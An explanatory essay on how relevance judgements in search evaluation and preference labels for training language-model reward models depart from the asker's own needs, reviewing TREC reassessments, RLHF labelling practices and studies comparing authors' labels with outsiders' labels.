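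The new judges agreed little with the original NIST judges. Cohen's kappa between the two groups averaged 0.11 to 0.19 across the four pairs of new judges, and 0.28 to 0.31 when Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant. Leaving out most of the easy rejections will have lowered these figures. The new judges in each pair agreed with each other more than with NIST, with kappas of 0.19 to 0.27 on four grades.

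Some of the disagreement was about how to use the lower grades. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both new judges wanted the distance or travel time from the airport to the city, and they set similar requirements for the top two grades. One gave partial credit to passages that only placed the airport near Paris, while the other rejected most passages without travel details. In nine cases, a passage went from the lowest grade to the highest. Some of these passages answered a question such as "do goldfish grow" without naming the goldfish, so the judge had to decide whether "they" clearly referred to goldfish.

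The ranking of systems was much more stable than the grades. Mean tau with the official ranking was 0.879 when all the labels came from the new judges, and 0.897 when some of the original labels were included, so about 6 and 5 per cent of system pairs, respectively, were in opposite orders. Most systems scored lower on the new labels, but a drop shared by all systems does not change their order.

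### Rankers based on language models

Under the new labels, traditional keyword systems mostly kept their positions, while systems based on language models, or trained to imitate one, moved most. RankGPT uses a general-purpose language model to reorder the results of an initial search. It fell significantly in the ranking when it used GPT-4o on keyword search results, but was steadier when the initial search used a neural network. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on larger models' rankings, often rose.

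Parry and colleagues also calculated how often each pair of systems swapped places over 10,000 random combinations of judges. Some pairs swapped often despite large differences in nDCG, and these pairs tended to include a ranker based on a large language model and another neural system. Under the averaging argument, large gaps should rarely reverse unless $s$ is also large. Very different systems return different passages, which would raise $s$, so these swaps might still be noise. Consistent falls in rank, like that of GPT-4o, are harder to explain by chance.

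One explanation is that developers have tested so many ideas on this collection that some systems now suit the original assessors' particular opinions. Parry and colleagues suspect this kind of overfitting, but they also attribute GPT-4o's fall to its sensitivity to the order in which it receives the passages. Order sensitivity can't fully explain the fall, because GPT-4o's ranked lists were the same whichever labels the researchers used to score them. The eight new judges, all retrieval researchers, may also have shared preferences that disadvantaged some rankers. Labels from the people who typed the queries could have helped to decide between these explanations.

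### A human ceiling of 0.81

Parry and colleagues tested how well a person could do as a search system. They sorted the passages by the new judges' grades and scored that ranking against the official labels. Averaging the two judges' grades gave an nDCG of 0.81 over the top ten results. Using the higher of the two grades gave 0.79, and using the lower gave 0.76. The best search systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80.

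Parry and colleagues suggest that a system scoring above about 0.81 may be fitting the original assessors' labels too closely. This is a reasonable warning, but 0.81 is an estimate from eight people, with a margin of error of 0.05. The judges were also at a disadvantage because they had only four grades to use, which left many passages tied. People still did much better than the systems on recall. Their averaged grades put 86 per cent of the relevant passages in the top 100, compared with 65 to 69 per cent for the systems, counting only passages the new judges had labelled.

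Voorhees had earlier proposed a practical limit of 65 per cent precision at 65 per cent recall, because people agree with each other at about that level. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, note that some systems for reviewing large sets of documents have reportedly done much better. Those systems use relevance feedback, learning from a person's labels as the review proceeds.

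Whether beating the human ceiling is a good sign depends on who made the labels. A system that predicts the asker's labels better than another person could has learned something useful about what the asker wants. A system that beat the ceiling on the 2019 collection would have learned to predict one outside labeller's guesses.

### Giving both groups a narrative

The lack of narratives might have caused much of the disagreement, so Parry and colleagues tested this on three queries, one with low agreement, one with middling agreement and one with high. The judges had already written two narratives for each query. Parry and colleagues gave one to half of the judges and the other to the rest, and had everyone judge the same passages.

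Overall, agreement was still much lower on the hardest query than on the medium-difficulty one, where it was 79 per cent higher. It was only a further 1 per cent higher on the easiest query. Parry and colleagues conclude that the wording of the query matters more than the narrative. No group judged under the same conditions without a narrative, so we can't tell how much the narratives helped. Three topics are also too few to test whether narratives make system rankings more stable.

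### How large a gap is safe

The averaging argument gives a rough rule for using outside labels. To keep the chance of reversing two systems below 5 per cent, the gap between them under the askers' labels must satisfy

$$g > b + 1.64\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $b$ is the outsiders' shared bias against the better system. With an $s$ of 0.10, the smallest safe gaps are:

| Topics | No shared bias | Shared bias of 0.02 |
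|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.062 | 0.082 |
| 50 | 0.023 | 0.043 |
| 200 | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Outside labels should be safe to use for telling a clearly better system from a worse one over 50 or more topics, especially if the labellers know the task and the two systems work in similar ways. On the 2019 collection, a standard keyword search had a precision at ten of 0.41, while a neural search with its results reordered by GPT-4o had 0.71. Outside labellers would need a very large bias to reverse that result.

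The best systems on the same collection are within about 0.02 of each other. With 43 topics and an $s$ of 0.10, the safe gap would be 0.025 even if the judges shared no bias, so the labels can't reliably identify the winner. More topics would reduce the noise, but separating the leaders also requires knowing that $b$ is smaller than the gap between them, which agreement among outside labellers can't establish.

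## Who writes the prompt and who picks the answer in language-model preference data

When researchers compare two search engines, an outside labeller's mistakes on one query can offset their mistakes on another. This helps less when developers train a language model on preference labels, because the model learns from them how to answer each kind of prompt. If labellers all misread one kind of prompt in the same way, the model learns to answer that kind badly, even if they judged the rest well.

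### From one choice to a reward model

Suppose someone sends "dog day afternoon meaning" to a chatbot. The developer generates two answers, one about the film and one about the phrase, and a labeller picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$.

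The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a labeller picks answer A over answer B:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, A) - r(x, B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent.

For each label, the training program calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeller's actual choice. It then adjusts the reward model to make the loss smaller. If the film answer has a lead of 1, a labeller who picks it adds a loss of 0.31, and one who picks the phrase answer adds 1.31. When a share $p$ of labellers picks the film answer, the average loss is lowest at

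$$r(x, \text{film}) - r(x, \text{phrase}) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 60 per cent pick the film, its fitted lead is 0.41. If the labellers are outsiders and only 40 per cent pick the film, the phrase answer leads by 0.41. Developers rarely collect many votes on one prompt, so the reward model has to estimate these shares from choices on similar prompts.

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. A high score therefore shows that labellers would probably prefer an answer to the alternatives, but the answer may still be bad.

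The developer then trains the language model to write answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. If the penalty is weak, a 60–40 split among labellers can produce a model that explains the film almost every time. With the outsiders' labels, the model would explain the phrase almost every time and satisfy 40 per cent of askers rather than 60.

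Reward models predict individual choices only moderately well. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of language models, reports that the reward model for helpfulness predicted 63 per cent of annotators' choices in Meta's own helpfulness test. Accuracy was 81 per cent when annotators had called one answer significantly better, but 55 per cent when they had seen little difference or were unsure.

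### What the formula leaves out

The score $r(x, y)$ depends on the prompt and the answer, with no term for who asked, why they asked or who picked the preferred answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to score those answers higher for everyone, including the students who need the grant.

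These students are all judging answers to their own questions, so using askers as labellers doesn't prevent the problem. The reward model still learns an average of what different askers wanted, or, if outsiders do the labelling, of what the outsiders guessed askers wanted. Askers' labels at least weight each need by how common it is among the people who asked.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others, provided that labellers compare all pairs equally often. This can differ from ranking answers by how useful they are on average. Suppose that a third answer briefly explains both the film and the phrase, and that each answer has the following invented values to askers:

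| Answer | Value to the 60% who want the film | Value to the 40% who want the phrase | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film only | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Phrase only | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Both, briefly | 8 | 8 | 8 | 50% |

The combined answer has the highest average value, but the reward model ranks the film answer first. Askers who want the film always choose the film answer over the combined one, and their labels don't show that the combined answer would have made them almost as happy.

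Outside labellers might do better here. If they know that the prompt has two meanings but not which one the asker had in mind, they should choose the combined answer, which is worth 8 to either kind of asker, while the film answer is worth an average of 6. If every outside labeller reasons this way, the combined answer wins all its comparisons and the reward model ranks it first. But labellers who have never heard of the phrase won't notice the ambiguity.

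Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that if each person makes only one comparison, the votes show how often an answer wins but not how much better it is on average, however many people vote. Fitting one set of Bradley-Terry scores treats real differences between people as noise. Aiyer and Shao prove that a fairly small number of repeated comparisons by the same person on the same task would be enough to recover the ranking by average value. But the proof assumes that each repeat is an independent choice, and people who remember their first vote may repeat it.

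The reward model also can't distinguish between different kinds of labeller. A 60–40 split looks the same whether two groups have firm and opposite preferences or everybody is slightly undecided. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences among labellers requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise choices.

One solution is to give the reward model some of the missing context. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) scores an answer $y$ to a query $q$ as $R(q, y, M)$, where $M$ is a set of facts about the user from earlier conversations. Context helps only if the model learns to use it. On pairs where users had a clear preference, this reward model predicted 73 per cent of their choices, against 60 per cent for an LLM labeller that had the same facts but no training on users' choices.

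A longer conversation can also supply context, because the prompt $x$ includes everything the asker has already typed. The evidence that this helps is weak. In Anthropic's early data, reward models were slightly more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation than on later ones, where the two answers may have been harder to tell apart.

### Contractors and other people's prompts

The reward model has no record of who made each choice, so we can only find out whose preferences it has learned by looking at how the developer collected the labels. We can classify the methods by whether the labeller wrote the prompt and whether they needed the answer. Labellers who wrote the prompt know what they meant by it, and those who needed the answer also have a reason to care whether it works.

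For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI relied mainly on labellers judging answers to prompts they had not written. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Customers had written 26,584 (80 per cent) of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, and labellers had written the rest. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs for the Bradley-Terry formula. To save money, OpenAI collected only one judgement per comparison in most cases.

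OpenAI told the contractors to infer and answer the question the user had meant to ask, even if the user had "mis-asked it". The contractors could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. This kept some of the worst guesses out of the data, but it also excluded the users who were hardest to understand. The contractors still marked about 8 per cent of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. The paper acknowledges that their reading of a prompt could differ from what the user intended.

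The customers who wrote the prompts didn't always need the answers either. Some were building products for other people. The paper's example is a customer who wants users to spend more time on a platform when the users may not want to. In such cases, the customer writes the prompt, the end user needs the answer and a contractor judges it. End users are rare in needing an answer to a prompt they didn't write, but they took no part in the labelling.

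OpenAI's researchers also influenced the labellers' judgements. They chose contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers' own rankings, wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. Labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, but some of that agreement may come from this shared guidance.

More recent projects have also used outside labellers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a public dataset for which three to five annotators compared answers to prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of people's conversations with chatbots. The final label is the average of the three scores that agree most closely. Dropping outlying scores reduces noise, but if only one annotator has understood an unusual request, their score is likely to be dropped.

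Labellers can be even further from the original need. In *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had 15 annotators compare answers to 125 prompts from existing datasets. Paid workers had made up 25 of those prompts, which came from Anthropic's data, so for these the annotators were guessing at a need that the prompt's writer did not really have.

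### Workers who write their own prompts

In Anthropic's early work on Claude, the same person wrote the prompt and picked the answer. For the helpfulness data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers wrote a message asking for help or advice, or for a task to be completed. They saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. About 20 workers supplied roughly 80 per cent of the data from one of the two recruitment platforms, so the average preference in this data largely reflected a small group.

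A worker who invents a prompt on request doesn't need the answer, like a TREC assessor with an invented topic. The worker does still know which meaning they had in mind when they typed a prompt like "dog day afternoon meaning". Anthropic's researchers noticed that workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Someone who needed the page would probably have clicked the link.

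Unlike most TREC assessors, Anthropic's workers didn't have to write a narrative first, so a worker with a vague request in mind could decide what they had wanted after seeing the two replies. This may favour the reply that looks more impressive.

Invented prompts also reflect what the developer rewards. Real users ask the same ordinary questions repeatedly, but Anthropic chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and discouraged repetition. The researchers suspected that experienced workers had moved towards more esoteric subjects as a result.

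Meta used a similar method on a larger scale for Llama 2. Its annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and said how much better their choice was. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons this way, including a separate set about safety. It also tried changing the loss so that the reward model had to score the two answers further apart when the annotator's preference was strong. This recovers some of the information about value that a choice alone leaves out, but annotators may not all mean the same thing by "significantly better".

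*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes much the same process, except that annotators could also improve the answer they had chosen. As the model got better, Meta asked for more complex prompts in areas where it was still weak. The organisers of NeuCLIRTech similarly removed topics with too many valuable results. Difficult prompts are more informative for training, but favouring them makes the mix of prompts less like what users ask.

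PRISM is closer to real needs. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them or reflecting their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Participants wrote the opening prompt, rated up to four answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest.

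Someone discussing their own religion or family may care about the answer even if they asked only because they were paid. Kirk and colleagues also linked every rating to a profile of the participant, so a reward model could include a term for the person. The profile describes the participant's background and values, but two people with similar profiles can still want different things from the same prompt.

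### Users who judge answers to their own prompts

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, doesn't pay its labellers. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. The site had collected more than 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

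Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give each model a single score (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), whereas a reward model scores each answer. Misjudgements on different prompts can therefore cancel out in a model's Arena score. The site leaves its prompt box empty and offers the models for free to encourage people to bring their own questions. Some visitors presumably need the answer, while others are trying out a riddle to see which model fails, and a vote doesn't show which kind of visitor cast it.

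Comparisons inside an ordinary chatbot probably come closest to gold judgements from real searchers. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers to their question and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own prompts but have no incentive to choose carefully. A user in a hurry may click on either answer to continue. The developer can't easily check for this, because it doesn't control what users ask and can't have an expert review every choice.

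Cai and Li propose comparing answers from a stronger and a weaker model. They assume that the chance of a user picking the stronger model's answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins in the whole population, and $\eta$ measures the user's attentiveness from 0 to 1. If the stronger model wins 70 per cent of the time, a fully attentive user should pick it 70 per cent of the time, and one who clicks at random should pick it 50 per cent of the time. The developer then keeps only the attentive users' labels.

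This check could also remove careful users with unusual needs. If the stronger model wins mainly because most people like its long answers, a user who always wants short ones will pick it less often and look inattentive. Google's ranking had the same drawback when used as a standard in the search experiments.

Chatbots also let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each rating applies to one answer, so it is more like a relevance judgement than a preference label. The Bradley-Terry formula requires two answers to the same prompt, so the developer has to find such a pair or train a separate model to predict the ratings. Users who rate answers may not be typical, and they may reward flattery as well as usefulness.

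Researchers can also pay users to judge answers to their own past questions. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants extracted recent queries from their ChatGPT accounts and compared new pairs of answers. The final data came from 87 people. They presumably wanted an answer when they first asked, but many would already have had one by the time of the study, like the assessors who gave Google their old searches.

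### Rubrics and AI feedback

Experts can write a task along with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A person or an LLM labeller then checks each answer against the list. In its simplest form, the score is a weighted sum:

$$R(x, y) = w_1 f_1(x, y) + w_2 f_2(x, y) + \dots$$

where each $f$ records how well the answer meets one criterion and each $w$ is the weight of that criterion. A rubric works like a TREC narrative, because it puts some of what the asker knows into words that an outsider can apply. It can also say that an answer is poor even when the alternatives are worse, which a preference label can't.

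A rubric can include only the criteria its writer thought of in advance. If an answer solves the problem in an unexpected way or contains an unforeseen error, a labeller who follows the rubric exactly may still score it wrongly. Experts who take a task from their own work may have needed the answer, but those who invent one on request are in the same position as Anthropic's crowdworkers, except that they know more about the subject.

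*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead derived its rubric from askers' choices. A language model read example pairs with the user's preference marked and proposed criteria that might explain the choices. One run produced 12 criteria after merging duplicates, and the researchers fitted the weights to the users' labels. Askers didn't have to put their criteria into words, but the rubric again describes an average user.

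With AI feedback, an LLM labeller picks the answer. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early version of this method, a model applies written principles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving LLM labellers nearly the same guidelines as human annotators, up to eight labelled examples, and notes on what a good answer to the prompt should contain. The examples come from a "gold" set, which here means that human annotators checked the labels, not that the person who wrote the prompt supplied them. Unless the instructions include the asker's own words or choices, the LLM labeller has to guess what the asker wanted, as a contractor does.

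| Method | Who picks the answer | Did they write the prompt? | Did they need the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Contractors | Mostly no | No |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, ELOQUENT | Hired annotators | No | No |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | Crowdworkers | Yes | Rarely |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Hired annotators | Yes | Rarely |
| PRISM | Paid participants | Yes | Sometimes |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | Yes | Sometimes |
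| Comparisons and thumbs in a chatbot | Users | Yes | Usually |
| Paid judging of past queries | The original users | Yes | Usually, when they first asked |
| Expert task with a rubric | A person or model applying the author's criteria | No, but the author did | No, but the author may have |
| AI feedback | A language model | Usually no | No |

The answers in the last column are partly inferences from how each method works, because developers rarely ask labellers whether they needed the answer.

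### What laboratories have disclosed since

These descriptions of commercial models come mostly from papers published between 2022 and 2024. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents on six model families, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, and found much less information about labellers and prompts for later releases than in the early papers. For GPT-4 and its successors, he found nothing further on how OpenAI recruited labellers or selected prompts.

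Anthropic's May 2025 document for Claude 4 says that workers on several data platforms select preferred outputs, but it doesn't explain where the prompts came from. Meta's April 2025 document for Llama 4 mentions human-written data from vendors, synthetic data, and classifiers that help select prompts. Neither document gives enough detail to place its model in the table, and neither do the documents Chalkidis found for Google's Gemini 2.5. The survey ended in September 2025, so it doesn't cover later models.

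Even a detailed disclosure can leave readers unsure who judged the answers. Customers wrote about 41,000 of the prompts used to train and validate InstructGPT's reward model, but contractors ranked the answers. Chalkidis reads the InstructGPT paper as reporting that customers supplied the preferences too, and wonders how OpenAI collected this data without training them.

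## How far outside labels depart from the asker's own in language data

Developers who pay contractors to compare answers rarely find out which answer the person who wrote the prompt would have chosen. A few researchers have collected labels for the same text from both its writer and outside readers. Most of them asked about emotions or motives, which readers have to infer because only the writer can report them directly. Fewer studies have compared askers' and outsiders' judgements of chatbot answers, and most of those are small.

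### Emotions in social media posts

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 posts that 123 social media users in the United States had written in the past year. The users ticked every emotion each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the same posts.

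Li and colleagues scored each group's majority label against the author's labels, using F1 averaged over the emotions. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Labellers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Cohen's kappa between readers and authors ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. On at least half of the posts, the majority of the dissimilar readers missed every emotion the author had ticked.

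The models beat the human outsiders by finding more of the authors' emotions, but their precision was no better than that of readers similar to the author. Some of the models' advantage in recall may come from the voting, because when three people choose from 28 labels, an emotion that only one of them notices is dropped. Individual readers had an average recall of 0.39 if they were similar to the author and 0.35 if they were not, which suggests that voting removed some correct labels. The models agreed with each other more, so they probably lost fewer labels this way.

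People who shared the author's background did only slightly better, although the difference was statistically significant. The models' median F1 stayed at 0.40 when they were told the author's age, gender and race.

Outside labellers did well when a post used words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Many of the other difficult posts came from Reddit discussions that the labellers couldn't see.

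The authors' labels had problems too. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts with obviously emotional language. Because nobody can check what an author felt, Li and colleagues kept a few labels that looked spurious. Authors also labelled posts up to a year old, so some may have been guessing at their past feelings.

### Asking chatbot users while they type

Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, avoided the delay by questioning people during their conversations with a chatbot from Echo Group, a company that recommends products to its users. After some messages, users saw a pop-up with four short questions and earned eight cents for each answer. They gave 185,548 answers in October and November 2025. Three of the paper's six authors are affiliated with Echo Group, and the paper promotes a labelling service on the company's website, so they had a commercial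 interest in the outcome.

To compare these labels with outsiders' labels, the researchers took 1,962 multiple-choice questions that 327 users had answered about their feelings or motives. When a user asked how to make a blanket, for example, the options in the pop-up were relaxing, giving it to someone, using it themselves and curiosity. Outside labellers read the conversation and guessed the user's answer from the same four options, so random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

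| Outside labellers | Matched the user | Kappa between labellers | Matched the user when all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 33% | 0.07 | 37% |
| Experts | 42–43% | 0.12 | 63% |
| Language models | 42–43% | 0.36 | 51% |

Mechanical Turk is Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The "experts" were 30 volunteers whom the researchers found through personal contacts and briefed individually. They labelled only 300 of the questions. If all four options were equally likely, the match rates correspond to kappas for agreement with the user of about 0.11 for the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.23 for the other two groups.

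The language models agreed with each other much more than the experts did, but were no better than the experts at guessing what users had answered. A developer who chose labellers by how well they agreed would have picked the models and gained no accuracy. The Mechanical Turk workers may have scored low partly because they were careless, since they finished 30 questions in an average of 9.1 minutes, too fast to have read the conversations properly.

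Disagreement with users means little if the users' own answers are noise, so Ma and colleagues gave three language models five of a user's earlier questions, with answers from either the user or an outside source, and had each model predict the user's answer to a sixth. The models were right 43 to 47 per cent of the time with the user's own answers and 38 to 44 per cent of the time with outsiders' answers.

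This shows that the users weren't clicking at random, but not that they knew their own feelings best, because the correct answer to the sixth question was again the user's own label. Someone who calls every motive "curiosity" out of habit would be very predictable, even if the label was often wrong.

The comparison of cost and speed also favoured the users:

| Labeller | Cost per label | Time per label |
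|---|---|---|
| User | $0.08 | 10 seconds |
| Mechanical Turk worker | $0.17 | 18 seconds |
| Expert | $0.19 | 34 seconds |

A user doesn't have to read the conversation first, so there should be some saving. The exact figures are less reliable because the ten seconds is the researchers' estimate and the experts' cost is based on a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour. The table also leaves out the cost of running a chatbot with 22,000 users and filtering out several thousand people, some of whom sent messages just to earn rewards. Language models were cheaper than any of the human labellers.

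### What happens to a model trained on the labels

Echo Group also used its users' labels to train a system that recommends products. In a four-week trial, users clicked on 7.5 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 1.4 per cent of the banner advertisements from an established advertising company. The first rate is 5.4 times the second, an increase of about 437 per cent, not the 537 per cent that Ma and colleagues report.

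The trial is weak evidence about who should label data, because the two systems differed in much more than their labels. Echo's system wrote each advertisement to fit the conversation, while its rival matched keywords and showed banners. The rival's advertisements also ran for only eight days and drew 24 clicks. To isolate the effect of the labels, Echo Group would have had to train the same system on outsiders' labels and run both versions at the same time.

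Yeo and Jaidka, in *Understanding Annotator Perception* (2025), came closer to that comparison. The writers of 1,400 reviews of expensive purchases had reported their own emotions and intentions, and 365 paid Mechanical Turk workers rated the same reviews, with two workers per review. The workers' ratings of what the writers intended to do next correlated at 0.47 with the writers' own.

They then trained small language models to predict whether a writer intended to recommend the product. The best model that used outsiders' ratings was right 64 per cent of the time, while a comparable model that used writers' ratings was right 73 per cent of the time. For the intention to buy again, the figures were 63 and 69 per cent. The comparison favours the model trained on writers' labels because the writers also supplied the correct answers, but the purpose of such a model is to predict what writers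 intend. A reward model that predicts askers' choices could similarly lose accuracy if it learns from contractors.

### Finding the careful users without gold labels

Cai and Li think users are the best judges of answers to their own prompts because prompts now cover so many subjects that hired annotators often don't know the subject. They identify the users who choose carefully by how often each one picks the answer from the stronger of two models.

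Suppose the stronger model wins 74 per cent of comparisons in the population, and four users in five are attentive, with an attentiveness of 0.98, while the rest are casual, with an attentiveness of 0.2. By their formula, an attentive user picks the stronger model with probability 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.24, or about 0.74, and a casual user with 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.24, or about 0.55.

A casual user is about 6.5 times as likely as an attentive one to pick the stronger model in 30 of 50 comparisons. Only one user in five is casual, so a user with this result has about a 62 per cent chance of being casual. For a user who picks the stronger model 36 times, the chance is about 1 per cent.

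In practice, a chatbot company doesn't know how many users are attentive. It starts with a guess, calculates each user's probability of being attentive, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Statisticians call this expectation maximisation.

The company also needs to know how often the stronger model should win. If users pick it 60 per cent of the time, they may all be attentive and the model only slightly better, or they may be mostly careless and the model much better. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen comparisons, so outside labellers would set the standard for judging askers.

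They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, and trained a language model on the labels of the 80 per cent who looked most attentive. In four experiments, this model beat the original one in 64 to 73 per cent of comparisons, against 58 to 67 per cent for a model trained on everybody's labels. The gain from filtering ranged from one to six percentage points, but there was no gain when the two answers came from the same model.

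The simulated users were all copies of one existing reward model, with random choices mixed in. None had needs of its own, and none had written the prompts. The experiment shows that the method can remove random clicking, but it does not test the assumption that users are the best judges.

### Arena votes that experts judged again

Websites that let visitors vote on answers to their own prompts allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask someone else to vote on the same pair of answers. Chiang and colleagues did this for a random sample of 160 Chatbot Arena votes, each comparing GPT-4 Turbo with one of two weaker models. Their expert labellers were graduate students at Berkeley, who spent three to five minutes on each comparison and checked facts with a search engine.

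Two related sites have run similar checks. *VisionArena* (2024) reports PhD students' judgements of 100 comparisons from a site where people ask about images. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two programmers with more than five years' experience judged 470 coding conversations after running the code.

| Votes checked | User and expert agreed | Two experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B | 73%, 78% | 90% |
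| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74%, 83% | 79% |
| *VisionArena*, without ties | 72% | 77% |
| *BigCodeArena* | 80%, 86% | 83% |

If askers often knew something that changed which answer was better, experts should agree with each other more than with the asker. This gap in agreement is about 14 points in the first row, 5 on *VisionArena*, and 1 or less in the other two. Careless voting would also widen it. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in their data to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, so private knowledge could explain little of it.

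These checks probably understate how much askers know in ordinary use. Some visitors come to test models and don't need the answer. The experts on the image and coding sites gave their own preferences rather than trying to work out what the user had wanted. Even so, the coding result is good evidence that an expert outsider can replace the asker when both can run the program and see whether it works.

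### Whole conversations judged from outside

Outsiders did much worse in a small study of casual conversation. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), 39 crowdworkers chatted with a language model, either about an emotional experience of their own or about a topic such as the piano, and rated how much they liked each conversation. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders gave ratings as if they had been the user.

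The correlation between the user's rating and the outsiders' average was 0.35 for the factual conversations and 0.14 for the emotional ones, and the 0.14 was not significantly different from zero. With only about 50 conversations of each kind, this difference doesn't show that emotional conversations are harder to judge. The outsiders also agreed poorly with each other, so the correlations were low partly because of noise that more labellers would have reduced.

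Other disagreements arose because the user had taken part in the conversation. In one conversation about preparing a tax return, the model began in a chatty style and the user gradually became more informal. The outsiders rated the similarity of their styles 4.33 out of 5 on average, while the user rated it 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user had felt obliged to adapt, which is hard to notice in a transcript.

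### Predicting one person's choice

Researchers more often use language models as the outside labellers. In *SynthesizeMe!*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could predict individual choices by 131 Chatbot Arena users and more than 700 PRISM participants. A model with 70 billion parameters, given only the prompt and the two answers, correctly predicted 57 per cent of the Arena users' choices and 54 per cent of the PRISM participants', compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

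Adding the participant's demographic details didn't help this model on PRISM. Adding examples of the participant's earlier choices raised its accuracy to 62 per cent on Arena and 58 per cent on PRISM, although the Arena sample was too small to be sure of the gain. A person's earlier choices seem more informative than their age or nationality, which fits the weak effect of demographic details on emotion labels.

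Ryan and colleagues kept only prompts that seemed open to personal taste and pairs on which five LLM labellers had disagreed strongly, so these low scores don't apply to typical prompts. On another test of personal preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model scored below 76 per cent in every subject area.

A low score also partly reflects the askers' own inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent where the first preference had been strong and 59 per cent where it had been slight. An LLM labeller that predicts 60 per cent of strong preferences is therefore closer to chance than to the askers' own 74 per cent, but no labeller could have come near 100 per cent.

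The paper treats the 74 per cent as roughly the limit for a predictor, which may be too low. If each label independently differs from a person's settled preference 15 per cent of the time, two labels agree about 74 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), but a perfect predictor of the settled preference would match 85 per cent of them. If instead some choices are completely firm and the rest are coin tosses, the limit is 74 per cent. The reward model trained on users' choices reached 73 per cent, so it may have room to improve.

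The LLM labellers also shared a bias towards personalised answers. Each pair contained one answer that drew on facts about the user and one that did not. Where users had a strong preference, they chose the personalised answer 45 per cent of the time. An LLM labeller chose it 67 per cent of the time, and an existing reward model that also saw the facts chose it 81 per cent. A developer who relied on either would conclude that personalisation was an improvement, when these users slightly preferred answers without it.

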